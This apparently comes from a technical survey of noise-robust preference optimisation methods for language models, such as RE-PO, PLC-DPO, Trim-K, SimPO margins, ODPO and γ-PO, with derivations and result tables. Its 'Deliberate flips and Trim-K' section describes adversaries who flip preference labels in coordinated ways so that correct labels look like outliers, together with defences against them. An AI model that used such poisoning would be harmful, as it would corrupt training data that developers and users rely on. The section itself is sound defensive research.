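| Method | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
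| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| RE-PO with the DPO loss | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also improved IPO, SimPO and CPO (a loss without a reference model) on both models. The gain averaged 3.4 points over all eight comparisons, though plain smoothing did better in two. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama.

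The 7-point gain on Mistral is sensitive to two settings. It came with a starting η of 0.9 and a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.1. Changing either setting lowered the win rate to between 30.1% and 33.4%, still 2 to 5 points above DPO. If RE-PO reliably recovered the true η, the starting value should matter less. The variation may also be ordinary noise between training runs, in which case the result from the best of eight settings overstates the gain.

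### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

RE-PO has no category for pairs without a real winner. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds one by softly sorting labels into three states (clean, flipped and tie), each with its own loss. The clean loss is the DPO loss L(m), the flipped loss is L(−m), and the tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero from either side.

The evidence is again the margin, but PLC-DPO first rescales it. It keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins and computes z, the number of standard deviations by which a pair lies above or below the mean. With the default settings, and equal starting weights for the three states, their shares are proportional to

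exp(z/0.55) for clean, exp(−z/0.55) for flipped, exp(−|z|/1.15) for tie

At z = −1 this gives 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tie. At z = 0 each state gets a third. PLC-DPO then mixes the three losses in these proportions and blends the result with plain DPO. The mixed loss gets more weight the more one state dominates, up to 85%, and an even split leaves plain DPO unchanged. Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can reverse the direction of training on a pair.

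Rescaling keeps the evidence usable when β is small and all the margins are close to zero. However, z compares a pair with the current average, not with a margin of zero. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a pair at m = 0.5 has z = −1, and PLC-DPO treats it as probably flipped even though the model agrees with its label. Some pairs always lie well below average, so the method will find flips even in clean data. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, with 5% of labels reversed, the flipped state received 27% of the total weight.

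How well flipped labels can be detected depends heavily on which pairs are flipped. Cho and colleagues measure detection with AUROC, the chance that a random flipped pair has a higher flip share than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 20% of labels flipped at random, AUROC was 0.73. When they flipped labels only on what they call hard pairs, it was 0.29 at a 5% flip rate, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. Cho and colleagues point out that the unflipped pairs also contain natural errors, but those alone would not give flipped pairs lower flip shares than unflipped ones. Perhaps many of the hard pairs were already mislabelled, and flipping them corrected the labels.

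The training results are better than these figures suggest. The table gives win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against plain DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three benchmarks with a reward model as judge:

| Dataset and share of labels reversed | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, 0% | 50.0% | 25.9% | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Nectar, 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
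| Nectar, 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| ORPO-mix, 0% | 50.9% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 49.8% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO performed about equally well on noisy labels, but only PLC-DPO did not hurt performance on the original Nectar labels. On UltraFeedback without added label flips, PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% and ROPO 59.6%. In a check on the same 7-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the two methods scored about the same on 200 AlpacaEval prompts (56.8% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO), but PLC-DPO scored higher on 80 others (61.3% and 55.0%).

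RE-PO performs poorly here, which contradicts the results in its own paper. The reason may be that Cho and colleagues train with a small β of 0.01. The difference between two answers' log probabilities then has to change by 100 before the margin reaches 1. With margins that small, w stays close to η for every pair, and RE-PO does little more than smooth the labels.

In an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full PLC-DPO method averaged a 59.0% win rate against DPO. Removing the flipped state lowered this to 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6%. The tie state may matter more when a dataset has many exact ties. After Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO.

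### Learning the weighting function

Dr. DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO all use a formula that someone wrote down in advance. Qu and colleagues train a small network to produce the weights. Their starting point is a calculation of what the weights should achieve. If labels for and against an answer get weights g⁺ and g⁻, weighted DPO recovers the clean preference when

g⁺/g⁻ = (clean odds)/(recorded odds)

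If flipped labels reduce a 90% preference for an answer to 82%, the odds in its favour fall from 9 in the clean labels to about 4.6 in the recorded ones. To correct for this, labels in favour of the answer need about twice the weight of labels against it. The clean odds are unknown, so the network has to find useful weights by trial.

The weighting function takes the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training has two levels. The method first takes a trial step with the language model on a weighted batch. It then tests the trial model on a separate objective and raises the weights of pairs whose gradients would improve performance on that objective. It then takes the real step with the new weights. Computing each pair's contribution exactly would take a lot of computation, so Qu and colleagues estimate it by shifting the parameters slightly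 in both directions and comparing the pair's loss at the two points.

Earlier methods of this kind usually needed a small set of trusted labels for the outer objective. Qu and colleagues instead require consistent judgements. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, and check whether the model still prefers the same answer. They use the model's own preference on the original prompt as the target if its confidence is at least 60%. This removes the need for trusted labels, but the proof that two-level training recovers the clean optimum no longer applies, because it assumes clean labels in the outer objective.

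They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 800 prompts per task, with GPT-5.1 as judge. The table shows wins minus losses against plain DPO, as a percentage of all comparisons. "Fixed weight" means multiplying each pair's loss by σ(m), which gives the same gradient weight as the symmetric loss, σ(m)σ(−m).

| Task and flip rate | Learned weight | Fixed weight | Dr. DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
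| TL;DR, 20% | 47.6 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 32.9 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 52.6 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 41.4 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 49.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 41.1 |
| Anthropic, 20% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 40.1 | 25.3 |
| Anthropic, 30% | 60.8 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Anthropic, 40% | 24.0 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 22.1 |

Learning the weights clearly beat the fixed formula in two of the six settings, TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped and Anthropic's dialogues with 30% flipped. The other differences are small for a sample of 800 prompts. On TL;DR with 20% flipped, the learned weights separated correct labels from flipped ones, averaging 0.72 and 0.33 respectively. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% flipped, they barely did, with averages of 0.52 and 0.50. The confidence threshold also matters. On TL;DR with 20% flipped, raising it from 60% to 70% reduced the win rate from 61.6% to 50.9%.

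### Self-confirmation

A model that corrects labels using its own predictions can reinforce its errors. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped and that the model orders 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors. The model disagrees with the label on 26% of pairs, made up of the 8% of all pairs where only the label is wrong and the 18% where only the model is wrong. Reversing every disputed label would therefore replace the labels with the model's predictions and double the error rate from 10% to 20%. The model would then train on its own mistakes and become more confident in them. If it ordered 95% of pairs correctly, the same rule would halve the error rate.

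A posterior probability such as RE-PO's w is meant to avoid this by correcting a label only when the model's confidence is high enough, which works only if that confidence is justified. In the earlier example, the model gave the label a probability of 2%, and w was 14%. If labels given that probability are right about 30% of the time, before taking the annotator into account, w should be 79%.

PerpCorrect has the most direct safeguard, since its trusted pairs come from outside the noisy data. RE-PO limits the damage by never training the model against a label. Cao and colleagues also start from models that already follow instructions well, but acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO trust the wrong labels. A good starting model helps less with DPO than with SimPO or CPO, because DPO's margins are zero at the start of training however good the model is.

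PLC-DPO can reverse labels, so it needs more safeguards. It uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, then phases in the correction, and it limits the correction on pairs where no state dominates. It also blocks the gradient through the three shares, so the model cannot lower its loss by reclassifying a pair. Removing the warm-up and the confidence rule cut the average win rate in the ablation from 59.0% to 48.9%, below plain DPO. To test whether PLC-DPO was reinforcing its own early mistakes, Cho and colleagues extended the warm-up to 30% of training, with 20% of labels reversed. Detection barely changed, which suggests that early mistakes were not driving it. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a high flip share also predicted disagreement between the label and a separate reward model, with an AUROC of 0.78. However, Cho and colleagues also used that reward model to judge most of their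 win rates, so a bias it shares with PLC-DPO would inflate both results.

The consistency test in meta-reweighted DPO detects judgements that change when the prompt is reworded, but it cannot detect a stable bias. For example, a model that always prefers the longer answer always passes, because translating the prompt doesn't change either answer.

### Deliberate flips and Trim-K

All of these methods rely on wrong labels looking unusual next to the rest. Someone who reverses labels on purpose can choose flips that support one another, so that the model learns the false pattern and the correct labels look like outliers. Dr. DPO then discounts the correct labels. rDPO has a different problem because its correction relies on flips being random. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, each flipped label shifts the gradient 2.5 times as far as under DPO, and the extra weight on correct labels is not guaranteed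 to offset this.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that does not try to identify the flipped pairs. They consider log-linear models, where each answer has a fixed list of features and training changes only the weight on each feature. Let v be the difference between the two answers' features and m the margin for the pair as labelled. The gradient of the loss is −βσ(−m)v for the pair as labelled and βσ(m)v for the reversed pair, so the two differ by βv whatever the margin. The length of βv therefore measures how much damage flipping that pair could do, and the defender can compute it before training, even if the label has already been flipped.

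Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest scores and runs DPO on the rest. K has to be at least the number of flips. If N is the number of pairs, S the sum of the K largest scores and δ the largest score that remains, then Trim-K's gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term is the effect of discarding good pairs, and the second is the largest effect that any remaining flips can have. The bound holds whichever K or fewer labels are flipped. If training stays within a limited region where the loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, the final parameters differ from those trained on clean labels by at most this bound divided by μ.

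This result limits the damage but does not guarantee an improvement. By the same argument, K flips can shift plain DPO's gradient by at most S/N, which is never larger than the bound above. Trim-K does better than plain DPO only when discarding the high-scoring pairs does much less harm than the worst case, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods.

Their experiments show the same dependence on circumstances. They trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit dataset, and reversed 30% of the labels. The table gives each model's divergence from one trained by DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. "Penalty" means an added term that discourages moving the parameters away from the reference model.

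| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Trim-K worked very well when the flips fell exactly on the pairs it removes. Against targeted flips, only 42% of which were among those pairs, it did worse than no defence. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming adds a little more. WDPO did best there, but its divergence was 0.096 even on clean labels, so its steadiness comes at a constant cost.

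Yang and colleagues also describe a version of Trim-K that reduces the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of removing them. It does less harm when K is too large. On clean data with K set to 30% of the pairs, the divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K.

In a full language model, the effect of flipping a label changes as the parameters change, so scores computed before training become outdated and the guarantee no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tested a small neural network on top of fixed features, with 30% targeted flips. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it further to 0.106.

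## Target margins that are fixed or taken from ratings

Plain DPO treats a narrow win and an obvious one alike. Developers can change this by subtracting a target margin γ from m inside the loss, so that the chosen answer has to win by more than γ. Some methods use one γ for every pair, while others take it from annotators' ratings. A rating-based margin can be small on near ties, where labels are least reliable, and large where the better answer is obvious. But if the label is wrong, a large γ pushes the model harder toward the worse answer.

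### What a target margin changes

The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(m − γ). Its slope with respect to m is −σ(γ − m), so the gradient weight is

σ(γ − m)

Setting γ to zero gives plain DPO. Here are the weights for three values of γ, next to those of cDPO, which trains on soft labels:

| Margin m | γ = 0 (DPO) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | cDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
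| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

A target margin mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. Setting γ = 2 makes the weight of a pair at m = 4 more than six times as large, while a misranked pair at m = −4 has nearly full weight even without a target margin. Correctly labelled pairs that the model has learned therefore gain influence relative to flipped pairs, but the weight of the flipped pairs does not decrease.

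Training continues to increase the margin m after it reaches the target γ. The weight is still 0.5 at that point, and it stays positive however large the margin gets. Xu and colleagues point out that γ only shifts the curve, so a pair behaves like one in plain DPO that started with a margin of −γ. Developers can add a stopping point by also using a soft label. The weight is then σ(γ − m) − ε, and the margin settles at γ + log((1 − ε)/ε), or 3.2 for γ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

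### A fixed margin exaggerates majorities

Suppose that 70% of the labels on a pair favour answer A and 30% favour answer B, because people want different things. If m is the margin in favour of A, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(m − γ) − 0.3 log σ(−m − γ)

The two groups of labels push m in opposite directions, and it settles where 0.7 σ(γ − m) = 0.3 σ(γ + m). With γ = 0, this happens at m = 0.85, where the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, matching the vote. With γ = 1, it happens at m = 1.43, where the model gives A an 81% chance, which plain DPO would reach only if the vote were 81 to 19.

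The target margin applies to both groups, but the minority's labels contradict the model and already have a large weight, so most of the extra weight goes to the majority. The same calculation for other splits gives these learned preferences for A:

| Labels favouring A | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% | 91% |
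| 90% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

For margins m well below γ, the loss is close to the straight line γ − m, so the losses for a label and its reverse add up to roughly 2γ. Symmetric losses tolerate random flips because this sum is constant. A large fixed target margin therefore provides some of the same tolerance, but like symmetric losses, it ignores how large a majority is.

If the disagreement comes from random flips, the exaggeration can be useful. In the earlier example, where flips reduce a 90% preference to 82%, a γ of 0.87 restores it to 90%. With the same flip rate, a 70% preference needs a γ of only 0.47, and a 99% preference needs 2.6. No fixed γ corrects all three, but a margin that grows with the strength of the preference at least changes in the right direction.

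### The margin that DPO already contains

Plain DPO has a target margin of its own, which becomes visible when we separate the trained model from the reference model. Let s be the log probability that the trained model gives to the chosen answer minus the log probability it gives to the rejected one, and let s_ref be the same difference for the reference model. Then m = βs − βs_ref, and the DPO loss is

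−log σ(βs − βs_ref)

This is a target-margin loss with βs as the score and βs_ref as the target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the target is negative whenever the reference model prefers the rejected answer.

Suppose s_ref is −20 and β is 0.1, so the target is −2. If training raises s to −5, the margin m is 1.5 and the gradient weight falls to 0.18. The model still gives the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the chosen one, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

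The paper goes too far in concluding that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only if the ideal model prefers the chosen answer in every pair, because the derivation of DPO does not need that condition. For both methods, the ideal s is s_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. If this value is negative, reinforcement learning also leaves the rejected answer more probable. The paper's practical warning still holds, because a low DPO loss does not guarantee that the model orders the answers correctly.

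To correct the order, the paper adds an extra margin to the loss. One version raises the target to roughly a chosen positive minimum wherever s_ref falls below it. Another, called Constrained Preference Optimization, uses a larger extra margin when the reference model gives both answers a low probability. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this second version reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals narrowly avoid overlapping.

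A negative target has an advantage when labels are noisy, though. If the reference model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the label may be wrong. Plain DPO measures progress from the reference model's preference, so training on a flipped label may never reverse the reference model's correct ranking. A corrected target removes this protection from the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong.

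### SimPO's fixed margin

SimPO removes the reference model and the hidden margin with it. Meng and colleagues define the reward of an answer with |y| tokens as

(β/|y|) log π(y | x)

This is β times the average log probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides a model's text generation. A plain sum would be lower for long answers because they have more tokens, so whenever the chosen answer was longer, training would have to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive answers, and the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

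SimPO subtracts a fixed γ from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 with a β of 2 to 2.5. At γ = 1 and β = 2, the target is a difference of 0.5 in average log probability, so a typical token in the chosen answer has to be 1.65 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the target is a difference of 100 in total log probability.

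Setting SimPO's target margin γ to zero lowered the base model's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%, but the instruction-tuned model's only from 32.1% to 30.9%. Both results were still above DPO's, so most of SimPO's advantage on the instruction-tuned model did not come from the margin. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate rose at first and then fell. A model can therefore get better at ranking answers while writing worse ones. A larger γ also made the chosen answers less probable. This can happen with both SimPO and DPO because their losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' rewards.

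It is also unclear whether the margin helps in itself or only makes up for the missing reference model. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, found evidence for the second explanation. When they added a fixed margin γ to DPO with β already tuned, performance fell steadily as γ grew, with or without length normalisation. They interpret SimPO as length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the chosen answer by the same factor per token, e^(γ/β), in every pair. RainbowPO mixes this imaginary reference model with the real one.

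### Margins from human ratings

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to rate each preference on a four-point scale and used the rating to set a margin in the loss of its reward model. The loss has the same form as above, with the difference between two reward scores in place of m. Meta tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest rating to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model on held-out pairs:

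| Rating of the pair | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins raised average accuracy by only about half a point. Accuracy improved most on the clearest pairs, and the large margins slightly reduced it on near ties. Llama 2's developers argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for the final model. But the margins also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which can disturb the reinforcement learning that follows. This drift is unsurprising, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows.

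Meta later dropped the margin, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Ratings may also become less informative as models improve. During the Llama 2 project, annotators put a growing share of pairs in the weakest category, where the margin is zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

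The average score gap across several reward models can set the margin instead of a human rating. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, this margin helped only slightly on strong preferences, because the gaps between those answers were already large. Combining it with soft labels worked particularly well on these pairs. This fits the earlier formula, in which the soft label gives each pair a finite optimum and the margin determines where it lies.

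Even with rating-based margins, a minority's strong preferences have little effect. Suppose that 70% of annotators find A slightly better and 30% find B significantly better. With Llama 2's large margins, these labels have targets of 1 and 3. Their gradients balance at a margin of 1.31 in favour of A, the same margin as if 79% had preferred A and there were no targets. If both groups had a target of 1, the margin would be 1.43, so the minority's higher target lowers it by only 0.12. The effect is small because the gradient weight cannot exceed 1, and the minority's labels are already close to that limit with a target of 1.

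### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the idea to DPO and gave it a probabilistic justification. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each answer's reward and picking the higher total. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the chosen answer's total exceeds the other by more than γ with probability σ(m − γ). Their method, ODPO, maximises this probability, with

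γ = α f(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

Here f is an increasing function and α controls the strength of the offset. The scores can come from people or an automatic classifier.

This justification uses only part of the information in a rating. "Slightly better" means that A wins, but not by much. If the rating meant that the noisy gap lay between 0 and c, its probability at margin m would be σ(m) − σ(m − c), which is highest at m = c/2. Training on a near tie would then move the margin towards a small, finite value. Under ODPO, a weak rating only lowers the target, and the margin can still grow without limit.

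Amini and colleagues usually set f to the logarithm and α to 1, which makes γ negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. At the start of training, a pair with a score gap of d then has a gradient weight of d/(1 + d). This is 0.67 for a gap of 2 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for both under plain DPO. ODPO therefore works partly by giving less weight to near ties, which is more useful than giving extra weight to large gaps when the labels on near ties are close to arbitrary.

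They tested this version on film reviews with a GPT-2 model, trying many values of β and comparing each run's reward with its divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs and two thirds of them with 7,500. Reaching a reward of 0.8 required a divergence of about 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 without it. Raising α increased the reward but also the divergence.

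In a second task, which aimed to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic, DPO had almost no effect with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity nearly in half. The gap narrowed with 10,000 pairs.

The evidence from human ratings is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summaries that people had scored on a seven-point scale. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 chose ODPO's summaries over DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 prompts per temperature, only the 62% result is distinguishable from chance.

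### Asking which preference is stronger

Two annotators who agree on the better answer may still use a rating scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the scale with another comparison. An annotator sees two preference pairs, possibly with different prompts, and decides which shows the stronger preference. The model's margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger one:

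DPO-PoP loss = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

Only the stronger pair receives a gradient. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. The method computes m_weak with a slowly updated copy of the model and keeps it between 0 and 10, because the loss was unstable without these limits. Like the other targets in this section, m_weak is a minimum that the stronger pair's margin can exceed.

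Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which preference pairs to compare. Iterative sampling matches every pair with the same number of weaker ones, so all pairs receive equal training. Random sampling draws two pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences are more often the stronger of the two and receive more training. With twice as many comparisons as pairs in the dataset, a pair at the 90th percentile of preference strength would be trained on about 3.6 times, and one at the 10th percentile about 0.4 times.

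The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, whose AI-assigned scores determined which preference was stronger. The table gives reward accuracy on held-out pairs, the win rate against plain DPO with a reward model as judge, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
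| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score gap as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score gap as weight on the loss | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Margins that varied with the strength of preference did better than a fixed one. Giving strong preferences more weight did not have the same effect, so random sampling's result probably comes from more than the extra training on strong pairs. Random sampling also ranked first under a second reward model unrelated to UltraFeedback, but only 1.5 points ahead of score-based margins.

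Iterative sampling ranked answers far more accurately than random sampling but produced worse text. It ordered more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones, and accuracy counts both equally. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfits to noisy weak preferences. When they replaced the judgements of strength with coin tosses, its accuracy rose slightly while its win rate fell. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from how the method samples pairs, not from the judgements of strength. Under random sampling, coin tosses lowered both accuracy and win rate, so the judgements did help there.

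In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences in a sample of 5,000 pairs. Excluding ties, its judgements matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75% of the time. DPO-PoP with random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the method using score-based margins won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods' results were within each other's margin of error.

Some of this advantage on small datasets may come from longer training, since using two comparisons per pair doubles the number of training steps. Chittepu and colleagues tested this on the full dataset by giving the other methods a second pass, and none of them matched random sampling. In a separate experiment with 7,500 pairs, they varied the number of comparisons but gave the other methods only one pass. With one comparison per pair, which made the number of steps equal, random sampling won 57% of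 the time against DPO, while score-based margins won 60%. Random sampling's win rate rose to 71% with two comparisons per pair and 77% with four.

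## Margins set by the model's own confidence: the γ-PO method

Rating-based target margins need a score for each pair, but most preference datasets record only which answer won. γ-PO needs no score because it sets each pair's target using the margin given by the model being trained. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the target when the model already ranks the labelled winner higher by a wide margin, and lower it when the margin is small or negative. They reason that a wide margin suggests a reliable label and a narrow one suggests an ambiguous pair.

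The γ-PO paper gives the example of a question about relieving stress at work. Outdoor sports (reward 0.9) and stretching at one's desk (0.8) are both good suggestions, so a label preferring one to the other means little. Talking to friends (0.8) is clearly better than drinking more alcohol (0.1).

But the rewards in this example measure the quality of the answers, while γ-PO uses the model's own margin m, which also depends on what the model has learned so far. A small margin can mean a near tie, or a clear preference the model has not learned yet. With DPO, every margin is zero at the first step, so every pair starts with the same target.

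Sun and colleagues argue that ambiguous pairs are common because a Mistral model's margins cluster around zero under SimPO, the length-normalised loss without a reference model. The mean was 0.18, and 80% of pairs lay between −0.37 and 0.84. These numbers look small partly because SimPO averages log probabilities over tokens. At the β of 2.5 that they list for Mistral, a margin of 0.18 between two 200-token answers is a difference of about 14 in total log probability. The clustering therefore doesn't show that people would find most of these pairs hard to judge.

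### Sharing out a fixed total

γ-PO starts from a base target γ₀ and redistributes it among n pairs, keeping the average at γ₀. With the model held fixed, it chooses the targets γ_i that minimise

average of −log σ(m_i − γ_i) + τ × KL(p ‖ uniform)

Here p_i = γ_i/(nγ₀) is the share of the total that pair i receives. The second term is a penalty for uneven shares. It is zero when all targets are equal, and the setting τ controls its strength. (The objective as printed in the paper gives this penalty the wrong sign, but the gradient in the appendix has the right one.)

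Raising a pair's target γ_i increases its loss at the rate σ(γ_i − m_i), which is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair and close to 0 for a pair whose margin m_i is far above its target. Since the total is fixed, the loss is lowest when most of the target margin goes to pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence.

Setting the derivatives equal across pairs gives the solution

γ_i = C γ₀ exp(−(γ₀/τ) σ(γ_i − m_i))

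where C is the same for every pair and keeps the average at γ₀. The exponent lies between −γ₀/τ and 0, so at any one time the largest target is at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. When τ is very large, all the targets equal γ₀ and the method becomes SimPO or DPO with a fixed margin. When τ approaches zero, the targets rise one for one with the margins. Every pair with a positive target then has the same gradient weight, and the remaining pairs have a target of zero and at least as much weight.

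### The training loop

A GPU can hold only a few long answers at once. According to the settings published with their Llama model, Sun and colleagues processed two pairs at a time on each of four GPUs and accumulated gradients over 128 pairs. Targets based only on the few pairs in memory would depend heavily on which pairs happened to be processed together. γ-PO therefore keeps a queue of recent margins, discarding the oldest as new ones arrive, and sets the targets over 256 margins, or about two optimiser steps' worth of pairs.

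Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the margin of each pair in the current batch and add it to the queue.
2. Start from equal shares and update the targets for the 256 margins 20 times.
3. Take the targets that belong to the current batch and discard the others.
4. Update the model with the loss −log σ(m_i − γ_i).

Each update in step 2 multiplies a pair's share by exp(−η g_i) and rescales all the shares so that they add up to 1. Here g_i is the derivative of the objective,

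g_i = γ₀ σ(γ_i − m_i) + τ (1 + log(γ_i/γ₀))

and the step size η is 0.5/τ or 1, whichever is smaller. The objective is convex, so there is a single solution to find. For τ of at least 0.5, the penalty term alone would halve the remaining error in log γ_i at each update, and 20 halvings leave about a millionth of it. The calculation involves only 256 numbers, so it is cheap. γ-PO increased total training time by 0.7% with DPO and 0.5% with SimPO.

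Sun and colleagues list these settings for the SimPO version. The last two columns follow from them:

| Model | β | Listed γ | τ | Base target, β × γ | Largest ratio between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 1.49 |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.5 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.375 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 2.72 |

The listed γ appears to be a fraction of β, because the plotted targets for Llama, Gemma and Qwen are around 4, 5 and 3. The Mistral targets range from about 0.23 to 0.28, which is below 0.375 and a wider spread than a τ of 10 allows, so that plot probably comes from a run with different settings.

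### What the targets do to the gradient

If the targets count as constants in step 4, a pair's gradient weight is σ(γ_i − m_i). The table below applies the Llama settings to six pairs that share one total, and compares γ-PO with a fixed target of 4:

| Margin m | Target under γ-PO | Weight, fixed target | Weight, γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3.2 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
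| 5 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

γ-PO lowers the target most on the misranked pair, but this has almost no effect on its weight. Lowering a target by a small amount δ reduces the weight by a fraction of about δσ(m − γ), and σ(m − γ) is close to zero when the model strongly disagrees with the label. A much smaller base target does not help. For a pair at m = −5, cutting the target from 0.4 to 0.2 changes the weight only from 0.9955 to 0.9945. The same cut on a near tie at m = 0 reduces the weight from 0.60 to 0.55.

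γ-PO can therefore restrain near ties but barely touches confidently misranked pairs, which is where flipped labels end up once the model has learned the correct preference. No choice of τ changes this. The solution gives a pair with a lower margin a higher gradient weight at every τ, whereas Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO reduce the weight of such pairs towards zero.

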